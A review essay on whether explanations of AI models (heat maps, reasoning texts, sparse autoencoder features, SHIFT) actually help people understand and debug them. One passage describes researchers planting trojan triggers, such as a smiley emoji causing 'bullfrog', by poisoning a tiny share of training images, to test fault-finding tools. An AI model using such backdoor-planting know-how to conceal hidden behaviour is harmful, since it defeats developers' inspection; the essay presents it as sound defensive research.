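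Baer and colleagues review earlier experiments that compared correct explanations with deliberately wrong ones. Morrison and colleagues found that wrong explanations made people, especially non-experts, worse at classifying birds. Spitzer and colleagues found that wrong explanations of architectural styles even harmed people's later performance without the AI system. These participants evidently did not recognise and disregard all the wrong explanations, but both studies measured task performance, not knowledge of the system.

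Heat maps have also helped people understand real classifiers. In a 2022 study by Colin and colleagues, participants looked at heat maps and a classifier's outputs, then predicted its outputs for new images. The heat maps helped when the classifier used the background to distinguish huskies from wolves, and some heat-map methods helped when it sorted leaves that untrained people cannot sort. Heat maps did not help people predict a classifier's mistakes on ImageNet photographs. Baer and colleagues note that the methods that scored higher on standard measures of correctness were not consistently the ones that helped.

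In the curve experiment, the simulated system always followed the true rule, so a correct heat map was right about both the system and the task. An accurate explanation of a faulty model would instead describe a bad rule. Baer and colleagues propose a future study that varies these two kinds of correctness separately, to see whether users notice flawed reasoning when an explanation accurately shows it.

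### Feeling able to predict a system

People may also fail to notice that they cannot predict a system. *Perceived System Predictability* introduces a questionnaire with six statements, such as "There is a consistent pattern in the system's behavior", and compares people's answers with their actual predictions.

The 200 participants in its main experiment studied a simple sentiment classifier that added up a score for each word in a sentence and labelled the sentence positive if the total was above zero. It made some obvious mistakes, such as labelling "There are better restaurants..." positive. Participants saw 20 labelled sentences, half of them labelled wrongly, and then predicted the labels of new ones.

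For two groups of 25 people, the researchers added random noise to every word's score. Suppose a five-word sentence has a total score of 0.5. At the medium noise level, each word's noise has a standard deviation of 0.4, so the noise in the total has a standard deviation of $0.4\sqrt{5} \approx 0.89$. The classifier will then label the sentence positive about 71% of the time, so even someone who understands it perfectly can't reliably predict the label more often than that.

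The noise lowered the number of correct predictions at both levels but had no significant effect on how predictable people thought the classifier was. Two sentences appeared twice among the 20 examples to give participants a chance to notice inconsistent behaviour. A noisy classifier can still give a repeated sentence the same label both times, so some participants may have seen no sign of the problem.

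In another experiment, where a fictional system sorted coloured shapes into classes A and B, the ratings did vary with how predictable the system was. The researchers suggest that people who read reviews have their own sense of which are positive, and that this gives them the illusion of understanding the classifier. That would fit the evidence on belief bias.

The noisy groups saw no explanations, so their results concern unpredictable behaviour, not wrong explanations. The groups that saw explanations all worked with the noise-free classifier. Some saw the importance of each word as a heat map, and others saw the same numbers as a bar chart. The heat maps made the classifier seem more predictable than the bar charts did, but people's predictions were no more accurate.

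### Believing the answer

For language models, researchers have mostly asked whether explanations help people spot wrong answers. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, participants judged answers to questions from a difficult engineering entrance exam. The answers came from DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out a long reasoning text before it answers. Each participant saw eight answers, four right and four wrong. The five groups of 25 people differed in what they saw alongside the answers.

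| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning text | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The paper concludes that reasoning texts and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are correct, but its figures only partly support this. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, though much more for right ones. The reasoning text raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. People who saw arguments both for and against an answer did best, accepting more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw only the answer.

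However, each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the standard error of a difference between two groups is about 7 points even if every judgement is independent. The advantage of seeing both sides, a drop from 54.2% to 46.9%, is about that size and could easily be due to chance.

Participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They found the one-sided arguments helpful in 83.0% of cases and the reasoning texts in only 56.5%. But a different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the arguments after R1 had answered, so they were not a record of how R1 reached its answers.

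The experiment measured trust in answers, which people can judge without knowing how the model works. For example, a participant can correctly reject an answer because it gives a speed in kilograms and still learn nothing about the model. Someone could also know exactly how a model computes its answers but be unable to tell whether a particular answer gets the physics right.

### Four faults and the people who looked for them

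An experimenter who wants to test whether people can use explanations to discover a fault has to know that the fault exists, and the surest way is to plant it. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes two such tests. In one, people see explanations of a faulty model and try to identify what is wrong with the model or decide whether to trust it. In the other, they choose between two models that perform about equally well, only one of which has the fault.

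Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted four kinds of fault in image classifiers:

- In the training photographs, the background gave away the class.
- Some training photographs had the wrong labels.
- The researchers reset some of the trained network's weights to random values.
- The classifier received images of a kind it had not been trained on.

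They began by checking whether the explanations showed the first fault at all. They trained a classifier on pictures of birds and dogs, with all the birds against a sky and all the dogs in a bamboo forest. The classifier then sorted pictures of empty skies and forests with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds. Heat maps from 15 explanation methods mostly marked the background too.

Next, 54 people acted as quality testers for a fictitious company that sold dog-breed classifiers. They saw photographs, the predicted breeds and heat maps, then rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend each classifier for sale, and gave a reason. The study used three kinds of heat map: gradients, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of an image.

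The classifier without a fault received median ratings of 4, 4 and 3, depending on the kind of heat map. The classifier that relied on backgrounds received 2, 2 and 3, and some participants still recommended it. Most participants had noticed that the heat map did not highlight the part of the photograph they expected, but they rejected this classifier less firmly than the other faulty ones, so their suspicion apparently didn't always lead them to reject it.

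Participants firmly rejected the classifiers with the other three faults, but mostly because the predicted breeds were wrong. The heat maps could hardly have helped them detect wrongly labelled training data. For the same photographs, the researchers found that heat maps from a classifier trained with wrong labels looked similar to those from one trained with correct labels. Participants still gave the classifier with this fault median ratings of only 1, 2 and 1. An experimenter who recorded only these ratings might have concluded that the heat maps exposed the fault, when participants had relied on the predicted breeds shown underneath.

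Someone who knows dogs can easily spot a wrong breed name. Adebayo and colleagues point out that people might rely less on the predicted labels in tasks where they have no expertise. People who check only the labels can also miss a spurious correlation, because the classifier gives correct answers as long as the background stays the same.

### When nobody mentions the fault

In ordinary debugging, the developer doesn't know in advance what fault to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an engineer who receives a classifier for knee X-rays and doesn't know that it detects arthritis from a hospital's tag on the image.

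The researchers planted three signals of this kind in sets of X-rays and dog photographs: a small text tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. In each case they added the signal to the training images of one class. To check that a classifier had really learned to rely on signal $s$, they added it to images that the classifier had not assigned to the associated class $j$ and counted how often the prediction changed to $j$:

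$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(f(x + s) = j \mid f(x) \neq j\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the predicted class for image $x$, and $x + s$ is the same image with the signal added. If adding the tag to 100 such X-rays changes 90 of the predictions to the associated class, the score is 0.90. The researchers counted a classifier as faulty if its score was above 0.85 and as normal if its scores were below 0.1 for every class and every signal. This test establishes the fault by changing the input, so it doesn't rely on any explanation.

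They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to assess classifiers of dog breeds. They told one group about possible spurious signals and gave the other no such warning. Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation, or only the classifier's predictions:

- a SmoothGrad heat map;
- a ranking of the training images that had most influenced a prediction;
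- scores from TCAV, a method that estimates how much a prediction depends on a concept the user has chosen, such as stripes.

Without the warning, none of the explanations helped people detect the fault. With it, there was evidence that one of them, TCAV, helped, but only for signals that people could see in the image.

The way these methods work partly explains this. TCAV can test for stripes only after somebody has chosen stripes as a concept. A heat map can highlight a hospital tag only in an X-ray that has one. If the engineer looks only at X-rays without tags, she has to notice that the heat maps of a faulty classifier look different from those of a normal one. When the researchers compared these heat maps on images without the signal, they could not conclusively tell which classifier was faulty.

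This is a demanding version of the problem because the engineer in the example has only the finished classifier. The researchers had added the signal to the training images of one class, so a developer with access to those images might find the tags by looking through them, though a blurred background would be easier to miss.

Heat maps also made normal classifiers appear to rely on a signal that they did not use. So someone who suspects that a classifier relies on a tag, and sees the tag highlighted, still has to check, for example by adding the tag to other images and seeing whether the predictions change. Adebayo and colleagues recommend using heat maps to confirm a suspicion about a visible signal, on images that contain both the signal and the class that goes with it.

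*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It proposes a way to compare types of explanation by how well they can reveal an unknown spurious correlation, and argues that some may be effective. The score measures the information in the explanations. A person might still overlook that information, as the dog-breed testers did when they recommended the classifier despite visible evidence.

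### Forks, cicadas and edge detectors

Some faults appear only on images that the developer does not have. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted twelve such faults, known as trojans, in a network trained on ImageNet. One made the network answer "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time when a smiley emoji was pasted anywhere in a photograph. Another made it answer "cicada" 30.8% of the time when the scene happened to contain a fork. The researchers planted the emoji trojan by altering only one in every 3,000 training images. The network's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 2.9 points, so standard testing would have given little sign that anything was wrong.

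The researchers tested 16 methods that highlight the important parts of an image. They made the task easy by using photographs that already contained a pasted trigger, then measured how well the highlighted area matched the trigger's position. Most methods did little or no better than an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines and has no access to the network. A pasted trigger such as an emoji has clear outlines, so a method that highlights them might appear to have diagnosed the fault even if it reveals little about the network.

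Casper and colleagues then tested methods that generate images from scratch to push the network towards a chosen answer. To find out what else the network might call a cicada, a developer could generate such images and look for other objects in them, such as a fork. The researchers judged these methods by how much they helped people identify the planted triggers.

The generated images were more useful than the heat maps, even though the methods that produced them started without any image of the trigger. The best of the seven existing methods adjusts the internal settings of an image generator until it produces a patch that reliably changes the network's answer. Casper and colleagues still saw much room for improvement, partly because people find generated images hard to describe. One of their two new methods searches for natural images that have the same effect when pasted into a photograph.

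Networks tend to learn planted triggers especially strongly, so a method that finds them may still miss weaker faults that arise by accident. But a method that misses a planted emoji is unlikely to do well in practice. Casper and colleagues describe their test as one source of evidence about a method's usefulness, not a sufficient measure.

### Which sentence led to the next?

A language model's written reasoning seems much easier to interpret than a heat map because it is in ordinary English. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether readers can tell which sentences in a reasoning text affected later ones.

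The researchers collected 30 reasoning texts that two openly available models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, had written while solving 15 primary-school maths problems. They deleted one sentence, kept all the others before a later sentence, which they called the target, and had the model write the target again. They counted the deleted sentence as a cause if the new target differed in meaning from the original. They turned off random sampling, so the model would have repeated the original target exactly if they had deleted nothing. A second language model rated how similar the old and new targets were, and the researchers kept only clear cases.

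Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 questions. For each question, they saw a problem, the reasoning text up to a target sentence, and four earlier sentences. Deleting exactly one of the four would change the target, and participants saw the start of the changed sentence as a hint. They took about 50 seconds per question and could earn a bonus for good scores.

On average they chose correctly 29% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. The best participant scored 48%. People with a scientific or technical background did no better than others, and neither did people who took longer over a question. Agreement was a poor guide too. At least half of the participants chose the same sentence for 25 of the questions, and that sentence was the right one in only 40% of those cases. (The paper's abstract gives 42%, which is not a possible result for 25 questions.)

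The average hides a large difference between the models. Participants scored 37.8% on texts from DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9% on texts from Qwen3. Readers therefore picked up something useful from R1's texts. On Qwen3's, they did slightly worse than random guessing, which suggests that they tended to choose certain wrong sentences.

One example suggests why. In a problem where James runs three sprints of 60 metres, three times a week, the model's target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right answer is the earlier sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model's next sentence begins "So first, maybe I should find" instead. A reader would naturally choose the earlier sentence that gives the 60-metre figure.

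The example also shows the limits of this test as a measure of what the model uses. The problem itself gives the figure of 60 metres, so the model still has it after someone deletes the sentence that repeats it. More generally, if two sentences contain the same fact, deleting either one may change nothing, and the test will count neither as a cause even if the model needs one of them. A deletion may also change only the order of the model's text, not its calculation or final answer. Participants knew that the question was about deletion, so they did get many of these questions wrong. But a reader who fails this test could still be right that the model needed the figure of 60 metres to solve the problem.

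*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason why a reasoning text can help a model without describing what the model does. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the only new information it carries from one step to the next is the text so far. The paper compares this to solving a problem on a whiteboard while losing your memory every ten seconds. You would write down what you needed to continue, and your notes might leave out most of your thinking or use abbreviations that only you understand.

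Their other example is a program that calculates the sequence 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, in which each number depends on all the earlier ones. The program needs the earlier numbers to reach 42, but the list does not explain how to calculate it. A modified program could add 10 to each number it writes, giving 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, then subtract 10 whenever it reads a number back, and reach the same result. Anyone who took the written numbers literally would misunderstand every step. The example shows that intermediate text can be useful without meaning what it appears to mean, but it is not evidence that DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3 uses such a code.

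## Do sparse autoencoder features make human selection more reliable?

FIND's thirty features each came with a readable word cloud. A language model's neurons are much harder to judge, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated patterns. Marks and colleagues tried to sort a small language model's neurons into relevant and irrelevant ones, but they could interpret almost none of them and gave up. They had more success with sparse autoencoder features.

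### Splitting activity into features and an error

At each point in a language model, the activity for one token is a list of numbers, $\mathbf{x}$. A sparse autoencoder rewrites it as

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_i + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x})$$

Each $\mathbf{v}_i$ is a fixed direction of length one, and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$, the feature's activation, is the amount of that direction in $\mathbf{x}$. The constant $\mathbf{b}$ is the same for every token, and the error $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x})$ is the part of $\mathbf{x}$ that the features don't capture. Training penalizes both the error and the sum of the activations, which drives most activations to zero. Marks and colleagues trained autoencoders for Pythia-70M, a language model with about 70 million parameters, and gave each one 64 times as many features as $\mathbf{x}$ has numbers. In most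 layers, roughly 50 to 200 features were active on a typical token.

As an invented example, let $\mathbf{x}$ be (3, 1, 0.2) and $\mathbf{b}$ be zero. Suppose one feature has the direction (1, 0, 0) and an activation of 2, and another has the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and an activation of 1.5. Their contributions add up to (2.9, 1.2, 0), which leaves an error of (0.1, −0.2, 0.2). To remove the second feature, a developer subtracts its contribution, (0.9, 1.2, 0), and the rest of the model continues from (2.1, −0.2, 0.2), which still includes the error.

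In these autoencoders the error accounted for 1–15% of the variance in the activity, but Marks and colleagues found that removing the errors from the residual stream severely disrupted the model's handling of grammar. People can't read an error the way they read a feature, so a classifier could go on using information about gender that sits in the error, even after a person has rejected every feature that looks gendered.

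Raters found sparse autoencoder features easier to interpret than neurons. Marks and colleagues recruited machine-learning researchers from an online AI safety community to rate the interpretability of both from 0 to 100. The 30 features with the largest effects in an occupation task averaged 81.5, and the 30 neurons with the largest effects averaged 36.0. But these ratings measure how interpretable a feature seems. Marks and colleagues noticed that raters often described a feature by topic ("text about politics") and overlooked grammar ("plural nouns"), so a rater can be confident about a feature and still describe it wrongly.

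### How SHIFT works

Marks and colleagues used these features in SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), a four-step debugging method that starts with a classifier built on a language model.

1. Software estimates how much each feature affects the classifier's performance on the training data, and keeps the features with large effects.
2. A person inspects each of these features and decides whether it is relevant to the task.
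3. The developer removes the rejected features by fixing them at zero.
4. Optionally, the developer retrains the classifier on the same data.

Measuring every effect in step 1 directly would mean running the model again for each feature, so the software estimates the effects from gradients. The measure $m$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the right label. For a feature with activation $f$, the simplest estimate of the effect of removal is

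$$m(x \mid \text{do}(f=0)) - m(x) \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial f}\,(0 - f)$$

If the slope is −0.3 and the activation is 2, the estimate is 0.6, which means that removing the feature would multiply the probability of the right label by $e^{-0.6} \approx 0.55$, lowering it from 90% to 49%, for instance. The straight-line estimate can be poor when the slope changes between the activation and zero, so Marks and colleagues averaged the slope over ten points in that range, much as integrated gradients does.

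In step 2, the person sees the texts from a large general collection in which the feature is most active, and the words whose probabilities change most when the feature is removed. Marks and colleagues rejected a feature that was active on words about women in biographies of women and made "husband" and "née" more likely. They kept another that responded to "nurse" and "RN".

The list of affected words is causal evidence, which FIND's word clouds did not include, but it concerns the next word that Pythia-70M would write. The classifier is a separate linear layer that takes the model's activity, averaged over a biography, and predicts one of two occupations. Someone who learns that a feature promotes "husband" still doesn't know whether it pushes this classifier towards "nurse" or "professor".

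### Professors and nurses

In the training biographies described at the beginning, every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. The researchers tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. They went through the 67 features left after Step 1 and judged 55 irrelevant to the task.

| | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
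|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Gender accuracy is the classifier's score when "professor" is counted as "man" and "nurse" as "woman", so the ideal is 50%. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

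The first two columns are easier to interpret after a little algebra. Let $a$ be the average profession accuracy for the two groups that fit the training pattern (male professors and female nurses), and $c$ the average for the two that break it. Because the groups are equally large, profession accuracy $P$ and gender accuracy $G$ are

$$P = \frac{a + c}{2}, \qquad G = \frac{a + (1 - c)}{2}$$

which gives $a = P + G - \tfrac{1}{2}$ and $c = P - G + \tfrac{1}{2}$. The original classifier was right about 99% of the people who fit the pattern and 25% of those who broke it. After the removals, the figures were 93% and 85%. So the 27-point rise in profession accuracy combines a very large gain for female professors and male nurses with a modest loss for everyone else.

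Retraining only the final linear layer, with the rejected features still off, helped further, even though the training data still linked gender perfectly with profession. FIND retrained in the same way, which may have made its abusive-language classifier more biased, so retraining may not always help.

### Why the gender-label comparison is not a ceiling

The fourth row of the table shows a comparison that the researchers call a "skyline". They used gender labels from the balanced data, which SHIFT does not need, to find and remove the 55 of the same 67 features that contributed most to gender accuracy. SHIFT achieved equal profession accuracy, which the researchers take as evidence that their judgements were highly informative.

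This skyline is not the best possible result, although its name suggests it is. The procedure ranks features by their contribution to gender accuracy and ignores how much removing each one reduces profession accuracy. For example, a feature that responds to nursing words mainly when the nurse is a woman may rank high for gender but still be worth keeping, because it is one of the few features that identify nurses. The procedure also scores each feature separately, so it can misjudge features that duplicate or offset one another. It removes 55 features to match the number the authors had rejected, which may not be the best number. The true ceiling would be the best result among all of the roughly $10^{20}$ possible subsets of the 67 features.

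The two selections must also have been quite similar. Any two sets of 55 features drawn from the same 67 share at least 43, so at most 12 of the authors' choices can have differed from the skyline's.

SHIFT's 13-point lead over the skyline in worst-group accuracy is not a safe basis for concluding that people chose better than the labels did, because the skyline's published figures are inconsistent. By the formula above, its accuracy on the two groups that broke the training pattern averaged 84.2%. If one of them scored 62.9%, the reported worst-group accuracy, the other would have to score 105.5%. The two groups that fit the pattern averaged even more, so neither of them can have scored 62.9% either. Perhaps the groups were not exactly equal in size, or one figure comes from a different run. The figures for SHIFT itself are consistent.

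### What the judges had to know

SHIFT divides the work sensibly. Software first establishes that a feature matters to the output, and then a person only has to say whether it *should* matter, which people can answer from their knowledge of the task. FIND asked people about every feature, including any that hardly affected the classifier, and compared their answers with the weights afterwards.

The software could not have resolved this question here, because a feature for "she" and a feature for "nurse" both improve the classifier's performance on the training data.

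The experiment's weakness is that the people judging the features had built the training set and knew that gender was the signal to remove. They present SHIFT as a method that works without knowing the unwanted signal in advance. That may well be true in this case, because many of the 67 features simply detected gendered pronouns or names, and a person who saw several in a row would probably suspect that gender was the problem. But the experiment didn't test this. Adebayo and colleagues found that people who had not been warned about a spurious signal failed to detect it with any of the explanations they were given, so knowing the signal beforehand is a real advantage.

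A fairer test would give the same features to people who know the task but not the fault, and would include other classifiers with different faults or none. It would also need a measure other than raw agreement. The authors rejected 82% of the features, so a judge who rejected every feature without looking would agree with them 82% of the time, while discarding all 12 features they considered relevant.

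The method seems to work beyond one small model. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) runs the occupation task on Pythia-70M and two Gemma 2 models, the larger of which has 9 billion parameters. Its technique for finding influential features, CircuitLasso, achieved profession accuracy comparable to SHIFT's and kept gender accuracy near 50%.

### A language model as the judge

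Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, automated SHIFT by replacing the person with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They wanted to compare autoencoders, reasoning that a better one should make it possible to remove gender without damaging profession. For each feature, Claude saw five texts that activated it and five words that it promoted, then scored how closely it related to each concept from 0 to 4. The software removed influential features that Claude judged unrelated to the intended task.

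The score for an autoencoder is the share of the possible improvement that its removals achieve:

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{removed}} - A_{\text{original}}}{A_{\text{best}} - A_{\text{original}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{best}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the desired concept. For the original experiment, the formula gives (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) ≈ 0.86.

The researchers labelled 60 examples by hand and revised the judge's instructions where its ratings differed from theirs. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, then reached 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. If the judge and the researchers each called 80% of the features unrelated to profession, they would agree on 68% by chance, and a kappa of 0.58 would mean that they agreed on about 87%. That is decent agreement, but the judge's ratings are not close to interchangeable with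 the researchers'. The kappa values may also overstate agreement if the researchers measured it on the same examples they had used to revise the instructions.

Autoencoders' scores with and without the judge's filter had a correlation of 0.81, so autoencoders that score well with the judge also tend to score well without it. This doesn't show that the judge contributes little, because the correlation compares whole autoencoders rather than verdicts on features. The correlation would be exactly 1 if the filter raised every autoencoder's score by 0.2, which would be a large improvement, but it would also be 1 if the filter changed nothing.

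Karvonen and colleagues define a version of SHIFT that works without a judge. It trains a second classifier to recognise gender and removes the features that matter most to that classifier. Gender labels can therefore replace the judge, at least for ranking autoencoders. But SHIFT is meant for developers who don't have such labels. Those who do already know what the fault is and may not need anyone's opinion of the features.

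*SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, includes a version of this test. Human raters and a language model both found that the features its software selected were interpretable and matched the target concept. This is some evidence that the automatic selection works, though the selection again relies on someone having named the concept.

In Pythia-70M's embedding, each token has a fixed list of numbers, which the model has not yet combined with those of neighbouring tokens. Karvonen and colleagues found that removing gender features only there raised profession accuracy from 59% to 86%. Removing them from the embedding and five layers raised it to 88%. Removing features of single tokens, presumably ones such as "she" and "his", was therefore enough for nearly all of the improvement. Judging those features is similar to crossing out words, as the workers in the LIME experiment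 did. The occupation task shows that people can reject gendered words, but it is a weak test of whether they can judge the more abstract features that make autoencoders attractive.

In the second result, classifiers built on a larger model, Gemma 2 2B, learned mainly profession rather than gender from the same kind of biased data. To get a clear test, the researchers treated profession as the unwanted signal and removed it, which raised gender accuracy from 64% to 83%. The profession features were as relevant to the biographies as before, and the researchers removed them only because the goal was now to predict gender.

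### When the label and the effect differ

SHIFT's judges can give the right verdict only if a feature's description matches what the feature does. The description usually comes from texts that activate the feature, and Arad and colleagues tested how well those texts predict the feature's effect on the model's output. For each feature, they listed the 20 words it promotes most according to the model's output weights. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating words that appear in that list. For the output score, they amplified the feature after the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured how far the listed words rose in the model's predictions.

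They did this for 100 random features from every layer of two Gemma 2 models. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, so the activating texts are a good guide to the listed words, but amplifying the feature hardly makes those words more likely. In the last third, the pattern was reversed, so amplifying a feature often promotes the listed words, but a reader could seldom guess them from the activating texts. Features in the middle scored low on both.

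Choosing features by their output scores made it easier to steer the models, which means amplifying a feature to push their text towards a concept. Excluding features with an output score below 0.01, about 60% of them, clearly improved the results for the rest, while excluding as many at random did not. The paper reports a two- to threefold improvement on a standard benchmark, but much of that improvement comes from comparing its own scores with lower ones published earlier. The best filter raised the score from the researchers' own unfiltered run from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer (1.9 times as high) and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another (1.2 times as high).

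Amplification also differs from removal because it adds activity that the model would not normally have, rather than taking away activity that was there. A feature that steers badly may therefore still matter when removed.

Automatic rankings of features can also be a poor guide to their effects. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that steering did not consistently improve as researchers added more of the top-ranked features. The researchers also replaced the lower half of the selected features with random picks from slightly further down the ranking. With ten features, for example, they would keep the top five and draw five more from the next ten. Some of these mixtures worked better than the original ten.

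### Features that stand for concepts and features that do jobs

Even a label based on interventions can mislead if the effect changes from one text to the next. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, distinguish value-like features, which carry a fixed piece of information such as a city's country, from pointer-like features, which support an operation whose result depends on the prompt, such as copying the word that followed the last occurrence of a phrase.

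To study the effects, they removed one feature at a time from the middle of Gemma 2 2B and recorded the change in the scores of all possible next words. They repeated this in up to 64 contexts for each feature and compared the changes. Their basic measure of consistency is the average cosine similarity between pairs of changes:

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq k}\cos\!\left(\Delta^{(i)}, \Delta^{(k)}\right)$$

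Here $\Delta^{(i)}$ is the change in context $i$, and $n$ is the number of contexts. If removing the feature always lowers only "France", every cosine is 1 and so is $C$. A copying feature might raise "apple" in one prompt and "car" in the next. Removing it then lowers a different word each time, so the cosine between the two changes is 0, even though the feature performs the same function in both prompts.

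Across three kinds of autoencoder, only 25 of the 10,632 value-like features with enough data had a single consistent direction. Around 19% had effects with some simpler structure, usually spread over several directions. Of the 239 pointer-like features, three had a single direction and three more had a structure with a few directions.

These features were important. Removing nine of them together cut the model's accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%. As a control, removing nine other randomly chosen features with similar activity left accuracy at 93.6% on average across 20 repeats.

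The counts need some caution because they depend on the researchers' cut-offs, and more than half of the features in both groups fitted none of the categories. The experiments also cover only one layer of one model. Still, they suggest a problem with judging features from a list of affected words. For a copying feature, the list depends on which prompts were sampled and may look like a jumble, so a person could easily reject the feature as meaningless even when the model relies on it.

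SHIFT's occupation classifier is less exposed to this problem than a system that writes text. It has only two classes, so removing a feature can only shift the balance towards one or the other, by a larger or smaller amount. In a model with thousands of possible next words, removing the same feature may amount to a different intervention in every sentence.

### Removing a concept during training

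SHIFT removes features after the classifier has learned to use them. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025, removes an unwanted concept while a language model is being trained further on new data. The researchers first find directions in the model's activity that represent the concept, for instance from autoencoder features. During training, they subtract the part of the activity that lies along each direction. For one direction $\mathbf{v}$ of length one, this is

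$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{v}$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is the model's activity. If $\mathbf{h}$ is (3, 1) and $\mathbf{v}$ is (1, 0), the model continues from (0, 1). Relying on anything along $\mathbf{v}$ then does nothing to improve its answers, so training has no reason to strengthen that habit.

Someone still has to decide which concepts are unwanted, and the effect of that decision is harder to predict here than with SHIFT. SHIFT lets the developer remove a feature and test the classifier immediately, whereas here the outcome depends on what the model learns instead, and it might learn the same behaviour through another direction.

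*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a method meant to find the unwanted direction without a human judge. In one example, the training texts teach a task but are all written in the voice of some persona. The method assumes that the persona is coherent, meaning that the model detects one signal in the input and shifts its text along one direction in response. It also uses the fact that training changes a model more when the model finds the texts unlikely, as a model trained to be harmless would find text written in a harmful persona's voice.

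Assuming a single direction is a strong assumption given what Hoang and colleagues found, although a persona present in every training text may well be more uniform than a typical autoencoder feature. The method also cannot distinguish an unwanted persona from a wanted one, so it would remove the voice even if the developer had wanted the model to learn it.

### Another seed, another set of features

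Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same model activity from different random seeds learn different features. If a person judges a feature that only one of them learned, they may be judging an accident of training rather than a part of the model.

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether removals carry over. The experiments used two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, in three settings that differed in the model, the layer or the number of features. Li trained five autoencoders in each setting and paired every feature with a partner in each of the others, so that the directions within pairs were as similar as possible overall. Li then removed a feature, separately removed its partner, and compared the changes $\delta$ and $\delta'$ in the model's output:

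$$\text{error} = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2}$$

The sums run over a set of test images. A removal carries over if the error is at most 0.25, so a partner whose removal has the same effect at half the strength would barely pass.

Removals carried over for 12%, 41% and 70% of the 2,560 pairs in the three settings. Almost no control pairs passed. For example, none of 4,608 pairs did when Li shuffled the partners among the trained features. Real partners therefore agree more often than chance would predict, but only 8%, 33% and 57% of the sampled features passed with their partners in all four other autoencoders.

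Features with similar directions did not always have similar effects, because two features can add the same direction to the activity but be active on different parts of an image. Li made copies of the autoencoders that kept every direction but swapped the rules for when the features were active, and none of the 640 pairs passed. Comparing what two features add to the activity on real images predicted the outcome much better, with mistakes on about 1% of pairs. Even so, one pair looked alike at the layer where Li removed the features but had clearly different effects on the output, including on new images.

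These percentages may not apply to language models, since they varied a lot even between the three image settings. But the same check would be easy to add to SHIFT. A developer could train a second autoencoder, ask people to judge its features without seeing the first set of verdicts, and compare the two repaired classifiers. The classifiers might behave alike even if few individual features match, because removing different sets of features can have much the same overall effect. If they behaved differently, the result would depend on the autoencoder as well as on the person's judgement.

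Li also asked whether a feature would keep the same name in the other autoencoder if the effect of removing it carried over. The available object annotations provided names for too few of the features to tell.

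## How can an explanation be tested against the model itself?

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people's opinions of an explanation should play no part in measuring its faithfulness. Anyone who could tell whether an explanation was accurate would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. For the same reason, nobody can write down the correct explanations to score others against. Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out using the correct answers to the task, because an explanation has to account for the model's mistakes too. Using those answers would also bring in people's ideas of what the model ought to do.

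They even rule out measuring how well people perform with the help of explanations. They imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when its output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Punctuation looks unconvincing, so users reject more of the wrong outputs and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its output.

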